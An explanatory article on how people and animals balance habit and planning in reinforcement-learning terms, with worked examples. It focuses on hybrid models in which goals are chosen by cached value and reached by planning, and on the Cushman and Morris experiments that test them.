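# Choosing goals by habit and planning how to reach them

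## Habits, planning and cached value

A person who has walked to the same café every morning for a year heads there without considering any other. One morning a fence blocks the usual street, so the person pictures the neighborhood and works out another route. Psychologists would describe the choice of café as habit, a tendency to repeat what has worked before in the same situation. They would describe the choice of route as planning, which means choosing actions by working out what they will lead to. Research on decision making has mostly treated habit and planning as competing for control of the same action. On this walk, however, the person seems to choose the destination by habit and the route by planning.

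The idea of two kinds of control goes back to a dispute about what rats learn. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that an action followed by reward becomes more likely in the same situation, and many early psychologists thought that this was all an animal learned. Edward Tolman thought that animals also learn a map of their surroundings. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace the modern field to this dispute and describe a classic result supporting Tolman: rats that had explored a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze. No reward had strengthened any of their turns during exploration, so they must have learned something about the layout.

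### Two ways to value an action

Both ideas now have a mathematical form from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act to collect reward. It uses four terms. A *state* is the agent's situation, such as standing at the front door. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next after an action, often only with some probability. A *reward* is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is. It depends on what the agent currently wants, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

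Model-free learning is the formal counterpart of habit. The agent stores one number for each option, its cached value V, and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the café has a cached value of 0.6, the learning rate is 0.2, and this morning's coffee is worth 1. The reward prediction error, r − V, is 0.4, so the new value is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68. A cup worth 0 the next day would lower it to 0.544. When reward comes only after several steps, the agent compares its old estimate with the immediate reward plus the cached value of the state it has just reached, as Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. This spreads value back from the coffee to the turn at the front door.

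Model-based planning stores the transitions and rewards themselves, and computes a value when a decision calls for one. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a paper of 2005, write the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

where T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, the sum runs over all the states that might come next, and the maximum picks the best action in each of them. At a final state the value is simply the chance of reward there. The planner thus looks ahead along every branch, assumes it will choose well later on, and averages over what chance might do.

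Suppose turning left gets the walker to the café on time with probability 0.9, and taking the canal path to the right does so with probability 0.7. When the street on the left is closed, a planner that learns of the closure changes the 0.9 to 0 and turns right at once. A purely model-free walker has a cached value of 0.9 for turning left and cannot use the news. At a learning rate of 0.2, one wasted trip lowers that value to 0.72, which is still above 0.7, so the walker switches to the canal path only after a second wasted trip. The walker cannot correct V directly because V is a single total, stored without the parts that went into it.

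Choosing by cached values takes little computation, because the agent only has to look up which option has the highest value. Planning takes time and memory, the number of branches grows quickly with each step, and errors in the model add up the further ahead the agent looks.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks just like one that presses because it expects food and wants it. Outcome devaluation is a test that tells them apart. Experimenters first train a hungry rat to press for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that makes the rat ill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food. If the rat received the devalued pellets during the test, it could lower the cached value of pressing by trial and error,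 and the test would no longer tell the two apart.

A rat that plans should press less from the first minute, because its model predicts that pressing will produce a food it no longer wants. Cached value gives the rat no reason to stop, because it records how rewarding pressing has been but contains no information about the pellets, and the rat has had no bad experience of pressing. Insensitivity to devaluation therefore became the standard mark of habit. In a second test, researchers make the food equally available with or without the action. An animal that tracks what its actions cause should then respond less.

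After moderate training (four daily sessions, in Drummond and Niv's example), rats press less once the food is devalued, but after extensive training (fifteen sessions) they keep pressing for food they don't want. However, rats trained to perform two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Entering the food tray, the last action before the food, also stays sensitive, though the evidence for this is thinner. Rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive however long they train, while lesions of the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, make even briefly trained rats insensitive.

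The evidence in people is much less consistent. Tricomi and colleagues reported the expected switch in volunteers who pressed keys for snacks: after eating one snack until they were sick of it, people with one day of training pressed less for it, but people with three days did not. Others have mostly failed to repeat this result. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce habits by extra training, including attempts to replicate Tricomi's study. Studies using the second test have also failed to show habits. Three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* gave people three days of practice at a key press that raised their chance of reward, then reversed the relation. The well-practiced participants cut their pressing as much as the others.

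Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of the apparent habits in such studies were not habits, because a person who is full knows that nobody will force the snack on them and may want to earn some for later. So they replaced food with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money, and after training told their 107 participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Twelve blocks of training over three days made participants no more insensitive to this change than two blocks on a single day. About two thirds of the participants clearly shifted away from the costly outcome, and the share was higher in the group with more practice. Those who adjusted least also tended to rate the costly outcome as less unpleasant, and data from two of the earlier snack studies showed a similar link between weak devaluation and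 unchanged behavior. These correlations are modest (between 0.2 and 0.32) and came from exploratory analyses, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but not necessarily all. The test gives clearer evidence when behavior drops at once, because the outcome's current value must then be guiding it, than when behavior continues, since the person may be acting out of habit or may still want the outcome.

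There is still evidence that people have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which well-practiced responses intruded when participants had to answer very fast, but disappeared when the same people had time to prepare. It is doubtful, though, that a few days of key pressing will produce a habit strong enough to control what people do when they have time to think.

### The two-step task

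A devaluation test gives one result after one change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, wanted a measure they could take on every trial, and their two-step task became the field's standard tool. Seventeen adults played 201 trials each. On every trial they first chose between two symbols, which led to two second-stage states of different colors. Each symbol led to its usual state 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other state 30% of the time (a rare one). These probabilities never changed. In the second stage, the player chose between two more options and either won money or did not. The chance of a payout for each of the four second-stage options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

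Trials with a rare transition matter most. Suppose symbol A usually leads to pink and symbol B to blue, but a player chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. Simple model-free learning credits the choice that came before the money, so the player should choose A again. A planner instead learns that blue is now a better place to be, and should switch to B because it is the best way to get there.

A made-up example shows that this follows from the formulas. Suppose the better option in each color has an estimated value of 0.5 and the worse one 0.3, and A and B both start with a cached value of 0.5. The player takes the better option on blue and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5. For the planner, the estimated value of the winning option on blue rises to 0.6. That makes A worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6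 = 0.57. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases.

| After choosing A | Cached value of A (B stays at 0.5) | Model-free choice | Planned value of A and B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.60 | repeat A | 0.57 and 0.53 | repeat A |
| Common transition, no win | 0.40 | switch to B | 0.43 and 0.47 | switch to B |
| Rare transition, win | 0.60 | repeat A | 0.53 and 0.57 | switch to B |
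| Rare transition, no win | 0.40 | switch to B | 0.47 and 0.43 | repeat A |

A model-free player therefore shows only an effect of reward, while a planner shows an effect of reward that flips after rare transitions. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants, who repeated rewarded choices more often overall but responded to rewards differently depending on the type of transition. When the researchers fitted a model that uses a weighted sum of the two kinds of value, the median participant put 61% of the weight on model-free values and 39% on planned ones. The study had only 17 participants, and they differed a good deal from one another, but later studies with the task have found a similar mixture.

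### Competition for control

If the brain can value an action in two ways, it needs a way to choose between the two values. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in their 2005 paper that it uses the more certain one. In their model, each system estimates the uncertainty of its own value for each action. Early in training, the planner's values are more certain because it can use one new observation of a situation to update the value of every action that leads there, while cached values take many repetitions to become accurate. With long practice, the cached value becomes more reliable for actions far from the food, because the planner's estimate gets noisier with each step it looks ahead. Simulations of this rule reproduced the pattern in rats, including the exceptions. The planner's values remain more certain for the last action before the food, which needs little lookahead, and when rats learn two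 actions for two foods, since each action then gets less practice.

A later account of the competition between habit and planning also considers the mental effort each requires. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, review the evidence that planning uses up limited mental resources. When participants in the two-step task had to hold numbers in mind at the same time, they showed almost no signs of planning. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain weighs the reward each system tends to earn against the mental effort it takes. Planning doesn't earn people more money in the original task, so they tested this idea with a new version in which it does. When the experimenters announced that a trial would pay five times the usual amount, people planned more in the new version but no more than usual in the old one. Uncertainty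 alone has trouble explaining this, because a bigger prize doesn't make either system's estimates more accurate.

Habit and planning may be less separate than the word "competition" suggests. Daw and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the two-step task and examined the ventral striatum, where activity usually tracks the prediction errors of model-free learning. The signal there also reflected planned values, more so in people whose choices relied more on planning. This is evidence against two systems that learn in complete isolation. It doesn't show that a single system does both jobs, because brain scans of this kind can mix several sources of activity.

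All these accounts, however they resolve the competition between habit and planning, start from a situation in which the possible goals are already given. The rat has one or two foods to work for. The player in the two-step task wants money and has, by Kool and colleagues' count, six states to plan toward, few enough to evaluate them all. A person at the front door in the morning could pursue any of an enormous number of goals, and planning toward each one to find the best would take far too long. Competition between habit and planning can explain why the walker turns left without thinking or stops to think at the fence, but not why the walker thinks about how to get to the café rather than whether to go there, or anywhere else.

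Kool and colleagues ask how we decide which goals to pursue. They favor the view that we choose a goal by its cached value and then plan how to reach it. Cushman and Morris tested this idea with a modified two-step task.

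## How a system can choose goals by habit and means by planning

Cushman and Morris argue in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) that many complex tasks need habit and planning together. Their example, which Kool and colleagues retell, is an experienced journalist who pursues much the same goals each working day, such as finding out what has happened that morning, consulting the editor, obtaining interviews and writing a draft. Obtaining interviews was worthwhile yesterday and probably will be today, so the journalist can choose that goal by habit. But the journalist has to plan how to obtain each interview, because the steps for interviewing the president are quite different from those for interviewing a political dissident.

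The hybrid of habit and planning that Cushman and Morris propose for such tasks has two parts, a goal selector and a planner.

### The goal selector and the planner

The goal selector stores a number V(s, g) for each situation s and goal g, which is a running estimate of how much reward follows when the agent pursues g from s. For the journalist, writing a draft has a high value in the afternoon with a full notebook and a low value in the morning with an empty one. The simplest selector is greedy and always picks the goal with the highest V in the present situation. In many models of choice, the agent instead picks higher-valued goals more often but sometimes tries others.

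The planner takes the chosen goal as fixed. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, a theoretical paper on how agents come by their goals, gives a convenient way to write this step: the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The planner can then look ahead much as it does in the two-step task, with the goal as the only source of reward:

Q(s, a; g) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′; g)

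As before, T is the transition probability. The value is 1 at the goal and 0 at any other end point, so Q is the chance of reaching g if the agent takes action a now and chooses well afterward. (Gershman also discounts later rewards, which gives quicker routes a higher Q.) The planner picks the action with the highest Q.

The planner's formula does not include V, so the goal's value has no effect on the route. The selector's rule does not include T, so new information about the route has no direct effect on the choice of goal. The definition does not specify what happens when the planner finds no route. A workable system would need some way to make the selector choose another goal.

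### Learning from success, failure and luck

After each pursuit the agent makes two separate updates. The planner corrects its transition probabilities from what it has seen. The selector corrects the value of the goal that the agent set out for:

V(s, g) ← V(s, g) + α(r − V(s, g))

Suppose getting an interview has a cached value of 6 for the journalist and the learning rate α is 0.2. The journalist decides to try a minister's press office.

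If the call succeeds and the interview turns out to be worth 8, the cached value rises to 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4. The planner also raises its estimate of how likely calling the press office is to work. Because the selector updates the value of the goal, not of the phone call, the journalist becomes more likely to seek interviews by any means, including ones that didn't contribute to today's success.

If nobody answers and the journalist gives up, the reward is 0 and the cached value falls to 4.8. The planner also lowers its estimate for the press office, so it may try another route next time. The goal loses value even though only the route failed, so a run of bad routes could lead the agent to abandon a good goal. A designer could prevent this by updating the cached value only when the agent reaches the goal, but the selector would then keep choosing attractive goals that the agent can't reach.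 Kool and colleagues describe the cached value as the value of *pursuing* a goal, which suggests that failures should count.

Suppose that on the way to the interview a stranger hands the journalist a leaked document worth 10. The cached value of seeking interviews rises to 6.8, although the interview had nothing to do with the document. A planner would attribute the reward to the stranger and hardly change the value it assigns to seeking interviews, since seeking them very rarely leads to such meetings. The selector can't make this correction because it stores only a total for the whole pursuit. Cushman and Morris tested for this mistake in their experiments and found it.

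### The argument from cost

The reason to accept such mistakes is that planning toward every possible goal takes a lot of computation. Kool and colleagues imagine a person who evaluates candidate goals in alphabetical order, starting with absconding with an aardvark, then absconding with an abacus.

Suppose a person has 100 possible goals and four actions available at each step, and has to look five steps ahead. One search covers 4⁵ = 1,024 paths. If each goal needs its own search, evaluating all 100 means searching 102,400 paths. The hybrid looks up 100 cached values and then searches only for the goal it has chosen. If a lookup counts the same as a path, that takes about 1,100 operations, roughly a ninetieth of the work.

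The hybrid saves less work when one search can serve many goals. Someone who pictures all 1,024 five-step walks from the front door will find the café, the bakery and the library in the same search, and can compare what they are worth. The full planner then does about as much work as the hybrid. So the argument is strongest when different goals need different searches, such as when one involves a walk across town and another a series of phone calls.

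A search that works backward from a goal can be short, but it needs a goal to start from, so comparing 100 goals would still take 100 searches. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that reasoning backward from a goal is easier than projecting every possible action forward. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) gives the example of a person who wants to eat at a cash-only restaurant but has an empty wallet. Starting from the dinner, the person sees at once that the plan needs a trip to a cash machine.

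Planning can also be made to require less computation without any help from habit. Botvinick and Weinstein describe agents that plan with whole routines, such as "buy movie tickets online", whose usual results they can predict without imagining each click. In one of their illustrations, a goal that takes seven choices to reach takes only two once the agent groups the actions into routines. With four options at each step, this reduces the number of possible sequences from 16,384 to 16. A person who planned this way could evaluate far more goals than the first calculation suggests. Choosing goals by habit is a sensible way to limit computation, but it is not the only way.

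There is evidence that limits on planning shape how people pursue goals. Prystawski and colleagues (2020) found that people pursuing goals in a complex, changing environment were substantially less efficient than an optimal agent. Models that made good use of limited attention and planning capacity matched participants' behavior better than either optimal goal pursuit or rules of thumb that ignored these limits. This supports the premise that planning capacity is limited, but it doesn't show whether people use cached values to choose their goals.

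Kool and colleagues predict that if people choose goals by habit to save effort, they should do so less when more money is at stake, just as people plan more in the two-step task when planning earns them more. On this view, the hybrid describes what people do by default, but they can still think about whether a goal is worth pursuing when they have a good enough reason.

### When a goal loses its worth

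Suppose goal A has a cached value of 8 and goal B has a cached value of 5, which is also B's true value. The true value of A then falls to 2. The learning rate is 0.2, and the agent still reaches A whenever it tries. A greedy selector picks A, receives 2, and lowers the cached value to 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8) = 6.8. That is still above 5, so it picks A again. The cached value falls to 5.84 after the second pursuit, 5.07 after the third and 4.46 after the fourth, and the selector then switches to B. Each of the four pursuits brought in 2 when B would have brought in 5, so the agent earns 12 fewer units of reward than if it had switched immediately.

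If the usual street to A closes on the second day, the planner removes it from its model and finds another route that same morning. The agent still reaches A, even though it would do better to drop that goal. A tendency to keep selecting a goal after it has stopped being worth pursuing is a goal habit. Good planning makes this habit harder to notice because the agent's behavior looks flexible and purposeful.

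How long the goal habit lasts depends on the learning rate and the gap between the values. After n pursuits, the cached value of A is 2 + 6 × 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5 when n is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take seven pursuits. With a softer selector, the agent shifts away from A gradually. Under one common rule, the odds of choosing A over B equal e raised to the power of A's value minus B's. The agent would then choose A about 95% of the time at the start and 37% of the time after four pursuits of A.

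A greedy selector can also keep undervaluing a goal that has improved. If B's worth rose to 10 while A stayed at 8, B's cached value would remain at 5 and the agent could go on choosing A forever, because it corrects a goal's value only by pursuing that goal.

Whether these mistakes outweigh the saved computation depends on how often the goals' values change. If a drop like A's happens once in a hundred decisions, the agent loses an average of 0.12 units of reward per decision. In return, it avoids about 101,000 path evaluations each time it chooses, provided each goal needs its own search. The hybrid suits the journalist's work well because the value of interviews stays the same from day to day while the way to get them keeps changing. It would work poorly in a job where priorities changed every morning but procedures stayed the same.

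In one case, the selector can take account of a goal's present worth. In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing*, O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) point out that a model-free system could in principle take bodily states such as hunger as inputs. If the situation s includes hunger, the selector can store one value for going to the café hungry and another for going there full. A person who has just eaten would then look up the lower value and stay home, without planning or first making another disappointing trip. This works only if the person has gone to the café in both states before. A report that the café has changed its coffee would have no such effect, because the selector has no stored value for that situation. A change the person has never met before is therefore a better test of habitual goal selection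 than a full stomach.

The hybrid makes a different pattern of mistakes from three other agents. The first has action habits, the kind that devaluation tests look for, which attach value directly to what it does. The second is a full planner, which works out both the goal and the means. The third also plans, but carries out its plan by launching habitual routines. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli describe such routines as running "open loop", meaning that the agent moves from one action to the next without feedback from the result of each.

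The table covers the case where every agent hears of the change before experiencing it and has not met that kind of change before.

| Agent | The goal loses its worth | The means stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Action habit | Repeats the action until its cached value has fallen | Repeats the action until its cached value has fallen |
| Full planner | Drops the goal at once | Finds another way at once |
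| Hybrid | Keeps choosing the goal until its cached value has fallen | Finds another way at once |
| Planner that launches habitual routines | Drops the goal at once, unless a routine is already running | Chooses another routine if the news comes before launch; if a step fails midway, carries on with the rest |

Outcome devaluation changes only the value of the goal, so it cannot by itself distinguish an action habit from the hybrid. In both cases, the person keeps working for something worthless. To learn whether the person is attached to the action or to the goal, an experimenter must also change the means.

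### Goal choice as a decision of its own

The hybrid treats the choice of a goal as a lookup, whereas Gershman's *Subjective functions* treats it as a full decision problem, one level above the choice of actions. At the lower level, the agent chooses actions to reach its current goal. At the upper level, the "actions" are goals, and the "state" is the current goal plus facts about the agent, such as what it has learned so far. The goal chosen at the upper level sets the reward that the agent pursues at the lower level.

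Gershman contrasts this with the options framework, the formalism behind Botvinick and Weinstein's routines. An option has a starting condition, a stopping condition, a stored policy for what to do in between, and a "pseudo-reward" for reaching its own subgoal. A model-free agent can store values for options and update them by prediction errors, just as it does for single actions. The hybrid's goal selector works similarly, but the hybrid plans its actions afresh instead of following a stored policy. Gershman objects that the options framework evaluates all options by one overall reward that never changes. He thinks some choices, such as the decision to have a baby, change what a person finds rewarding. The hybrid shares this limitation, because it scores every goal by the same experienced reward r.

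Gershman acknowledges that any two-level problem of this kind can also be written as a single larger problem. Using two levels makes the search smaller, since an agent that has settled on a goal can ignore whatever doesn't bear on reaching it, but the agent may persist with a poor goal. People do this too, and Gershman suggests that it may help them when many goals compete for attention or when rewards are rare.

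An agent at the upper level needs some way to score goals, and Gershman proposes the prediction errors that it can expect while pursuing them. When the agent adds up the errors along a whole pursuit, the estimated values of the states in the middle cancel, because each one enters with a plus sign when the agent reaches the state and with a minus sign when it moves on. What remains is

U = V − V̂

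where V is the value that the agent would really get by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its estimate at the outset. (The cancellation requires that the agent hold its estimates steady while it adds up the errors.) The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects, and loses interest in a goal once its estimate is accurate.

Suppose every goal pays 1 on arrival, so that a goal's value depends only on how reliably and how soon the agent gets there. A goal the agent has mastered has a true value of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.9, so U is 0. A goal it is still learning to reach has a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2, so U is 0.3. Gershman's agent picks the second goal, while a selector that uses accurate values picks the first. This helps explain how an agent comes to pursue goals that have never brought it any reward, which cached values don't explain. Gershman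 describes an experiment in which a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral, sensibly pursuing a new and rather pointless goal.

The journalist is harder for this account to explain, because obtaining interviews holds few surprises after twenty years, yet the journalist still does it every day. Gershman allows for such cases with a weighted mixture of V and U. In the example above, the agent chooses the mastered goal once V has more than about 43% of the weight. The agent also has to predict how far a goal will exceed its own estimate, which is difficult in practice, though it could perhaps learn this from recent surprises. Gershman says that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and he reports no new experiment. He also notes that Cushman and Morris's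 results fit a model with learned goal values but might fit his own account too. Testing whether people keep choosing a goal they already know well would distinguish the two more clearly, because cached value, unlike expected surprise, favors such a goal for as long as it remains rewarding.

### Selecting a goal and being engaged in it

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues divide mental life into two phases. In the goal-selection phase, a person carefully weighs the benefits and drawbacks of possible goals. Once the person chooses one, the goal-engaged phase begins, and progress toward the goal becomes the main source of reward. Each step closer brings a small burst of dopamine, a chemical signal that strengthens the actions leading up to it. On their account, this is why a person may find it hard to decide which game to play and then play solitaire for hours.

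O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulated rat that works this way. It lives in a maze with four landmarks, where it can find meat, water, sugar or vegetables, and on each run it has two needs to satisfy. By exploring at random, it first learns what each landmark offers and what may be wrong with it. The vegetables, for example, are bitter 80% of the time. When the rat is thirsty and short of vitamins, the plans to approach water and vegetables both become active. The plan for vegetables then activates the memory of bitterness, which suppresses that plan, so the rat chooses water. The model keeps this goal active while the rat turns until it sees the right landmark and walks toward it.

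The simulation shows that the parts can work together, but the modelers trained the simulated rat's vision and approach behavior beforehand and programmed the switch from selection to engagement by hand. In two studies of real rats that used the same maze, neurons in the ventral striatum fired at the start of a run and again toward the end, while neurons in the dorsal striatum fired at various points along the way, especially at the turn. This pattern fits the idea that one process sets and releases the goal while another chooses the actions, but it doesn't show how carefully the rats weighed their options at the start.

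Like the hybrid, this two-phase account separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. When progress stalls, O'Reilly and colleagues expect a person to try another plan well before giving up the goal. The two accounts differ on when the agent deliberates. In the hybrid, the agent chooses a goal without considering its consequences afresh and deliberates afterward. In the two-phase account, a person's judgment is most balanced when selecting a goal and loses that balance during pursuit. On this account, a hungry animal that has learned that a food now tastes bad should take this into account when it next selects a goal.

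The timing of the news should therefore matter. Suppose a person hears, before setting out, that goal A is now worth only 2. The two-phase account predicts a switch to B, whereas the hybrid predicts four more trips to A. If the person hears the news halfway to A, both accounts predict that he or she may well carry on, but on the two-phase account the person should stop choosing A after that trip.

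In the model from the later paper by O'Reilly and colleagues, the brain learns how much thinking to do. One part proposes a plan, another predicts its outcome, and a third accepts the plan or rejects it, in which case the first part proposes another. An outer loop, which learns from reward without a model of the world, sets how much of this checking to do. When time is short or little is at stake, the model can accept the first proposal without predicting anything. O'Reilly and colleagues compare this outer loop to Cushman and Morris's hierarchy, but in their own model the same brain circuits return to the larger goals from time to time during the task. The network they built receives its goal as an input, so its results concern the choice of plans rather than goals. If the same process also chose goals, quickly accepting the usual goal would look like habitual goal selection, and a longer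 round of predictions would look like full planning.

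## The Cushman and Morris experiments on goal choice

People need a goal before they can plan, and Cushman (2013), in *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, asked how they get one. Two years later, he and Adam Morris tested the hybrid, in which people choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it, in experiments reported in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. They had to work around the fact that an experimenter can see which button a person presses but not which goal the person has in mind.

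The standard two-step task doesn't solve this problem. Each first-stage symbol usually leads to a different color, A to pink and B to blue, so a player who has come to value symbol A and one who has come to value reaching pink will both press A. To tell these players apart, the task needs two different actions that lead to the same goal.

### Four actions and three colors

Cushman and Morris used several modified versions of the task, one of which Kool and colleagues describe. That version has four first-stage actions, numbered 1 to 4, and each trial offers the player two of them. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, while actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Each action also has the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead. A reward may follow any of the screens. When one of the actions offered usually leads to blue and the other to red, the player's choice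 shows which color they are trying to reach.

Suppose a player picks action 1, reaches blue and earns a large reward. If the next trial offers actions 2 and 3, a planner will pick action 3 because it also leads to blue. A player who has stored a high value for the goal of reaching blue will do the same, so their choices on this trial don't show which method they used. Kool and colleagues use this kind of transfer as a sign of planning in their version of the two-step task, where each trial begins in one of two starting states that give access to the same pair of second-stage states. A reward earned from one starting state should influence a planner's next choice equally from either, but it would change cached action values only for the starting state just used.

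The rare green trials are more informative. Suppose the player picks action 1, lands on green and earns a large reward. A player who plans raises their estimate of green's value, but has no reason to prefer any action because all four lead to green equally often. A player who caches the values of actions credits action 1 and learns nothing about action 3. A player who caches the values of goals credits blue, the color they were aiming for, which makes both action 1 and action 3 more attractive.

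As a made-up example of how the predictions follow, suppose each action leads to its usual color 80% of the time and to green 20% of the time. Each color has been worth 2 points so far, every cached value is also 2, and green now gives 7 points. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value that the player updates rises to 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3. For the planner, this is the value of green, so each action is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2.

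| Player | What rises from 2 to 3 | Action 1 | Action 3 | Actions 2 and 4 | Choice between 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Value of green | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | No preference |
| Cached values for actions | Value of action 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No preference |
| Cached values for goals | Value of heading for blue | 3 | 3 | 2 | Prefers 3 |

If the odds of choosing one option over another again equal e raised to the difference in their values, the player in the last row picks action 3 over action 2 about 73% of the time. The other two players pick it half the time. A bad result should have the opposite effect. If the player lost 3 points at green, the cached value of heading for blue would fall to 1, and the player would tend to avoid action 3.

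An experiment of this kind needs many trials, because only about one in ten lets the experimenter see whether the reward has carried over to a different action with the same goal. With these probabilities, green appears on one trial in five. If every offer pairs a blue action with a red one at random, half of the offers that follow a green trial will include the action the player has just used, and only the other half can provide the test.

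Kool and colleagues report that, across several experiments, a reward that followed action 1 and a green screen influenced whether participants later chose action 3. Cushman and Morris describe this as a spontaneous use of the hybrid. Kool and colleagues' summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much of people's behavior the hybrid explains.

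### Credit for a goal that the player never reached

Ordinary model-free learning gives credit to events that actually took place. On the critical trial, the player pressed action 1, saw green and received points. Blue never appeared, and the player didn't press action 3. Action 3 is connected to the reward only because both actions usually lead to blue. If the reward makes action 3 more attractive, the most likely explanation is that the player was heading for blue when choosing action 1 and then gave blue the credit for the points, which is the same mistake the journalist with the leaked document makes.

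This interpretation makes two claims, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. The first is that the player stores a value for a goal, because the reward's effect carries over from action 1 to action 3. The second is that the player looks this value up instead of planning, because a reward on green has an effect and a planner would ignore it.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, because Cushman and Morris's participants responded to the reward. A player who simply kept heading for blue would do so equally often after a good and a bad result on green. Some people do stick with a goal regardless of its results, and *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* measures this tendency separately from planning and model-free learning.

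### Grouping actions that share an outcome

A player might transfer value from action 1 to action 3 without having blue as a goal. After many trials, the player may treat the two actions as equivalent, like two switches for the same lamp. A reward for using one would then raise the value of both. On the next trial, the player could pick action 3 because of that higher value, without thinking about where the action leads.

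The player might also use knowledge of the task when assigning credit, rather than when choosing. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* examines how people credit their actions after working out what happened, as when the victim of a card shark realizes that some early wins were not luck. In the four-action task, a player who knows that actions 1 and 3 both lead to blue might raise the cached values of both after the reward. The player would then only need to look up action values to make the next choice, and would store no value for blue.

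A fifth action would help test both explanations. After the large reward on green, the experimenter could introduce action 5 and show that it leads to blue. A player who values reaching blue should immediately favor action 5 over a red action, but one who has only raised the values of actions 1 and 3 has no stored value for action 5 and so no reason to favor it. The experimenter could also announce that action 3 now leads to red. A player heading for blue should drop action 3 at once, while one who has cached a high value for it would keep choosing it for a while.

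The grouping explanation could still fit the result of the test with action 5 if the player adds the new action to the group on learning that it leads to blue. But group membership would then depend on what the player expects each action to lead to, so valuing the group would differ little from valuing the goal.

The original design contains a weaker version of this test. Because the pair of actions on offer keeps changing, a player who wants blue often can't repeat the action that worked last time and must find another. Switching actions shows some flexibility, but players have practiced each of the four actions many times, so they could have learned which ones lead to the same color.

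### Misunderstanding the task

Another objection, which comes from research on the standard two-step task, is that players may have goals but not choose them by cached value. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that participants given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. They suggest that many people in earlier studies were planning too, but with a mistaken idea of how the task worked.

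Feher da Silva and Hare presented an early version of this work as a poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018). They used a story in the instructions to give a reason for the rare transitions. Without such a reason, a player may well wonder what a rare transition means and could conclude that the rules have changed. Twenty-one people played a version about magic carpets, and 24 played one about spaceships.

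In the earlier example from the standard task, a planner with the correct probabilities switches to B after a win on a rare transition from A to blue. But suppose the player takes the surprise as a sign that the symbols have swapped places, so that A now leads to blue and B to pink 70% of the time. The planner's formula then gives A a value of 0.57 and B 0.53. The player repeats A because of planning, but a researcher could mistake this for model-free learning, which would produce the same choice.

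This finding is a problem for the hybrid as well as for cached action values, because someone who chooses between pink and blue by cached value would also look model-free in the standard task. Such a player picks A to reach pink, lands on blue, wins, credits pink and picks A again. If good instructions remove most of the model-free pattern, they also remove most of the evidence for this kind of goal choice in that task. Better instructions might have the same effect in the four-action task.

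However, Cushman and Morris's result requires a more specific mistake. A player who wrongly thinks that action 1 often leads to green will favor action 1 after a reward at green, but has no reason to favor action 3. The player has to be wrong about both blue actions. Suppose a player believes that blue actions lead to green 30% of the time and red actions only 10%. Once the value of green has risen to 3, this player values the blue actions at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 and the red ones at 2.1, and so prefers action 3 to action 2.

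The experimenter can detect a fixed mistake like this by looking at trials on which a red action led to green. After a reward on such a trial, the mistaken player would still favor the blue actions, thinking they are the best way back to green. A player with cached goal values would favor the red actions, because red was the player's goal.

A belief that changes after every surprise is harder to rule out. After action 1 leads to green, the player may raise the estimated chance that any blue action leads to green from 20% to 36% (again using a learning rate of 0.2). The blue actions are then worth 2.36 and the red ones 2.2. If action 2 had led to green instead, the red actions would have been worth more. This player's preferences shift in the same direction as those of a player with cached goal values, but with these numbers the options differ by only 0.16 instead of 1. The size of the effect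 alone can't distinguish the two kinds of player, because some people respond strongly to small differences in value.

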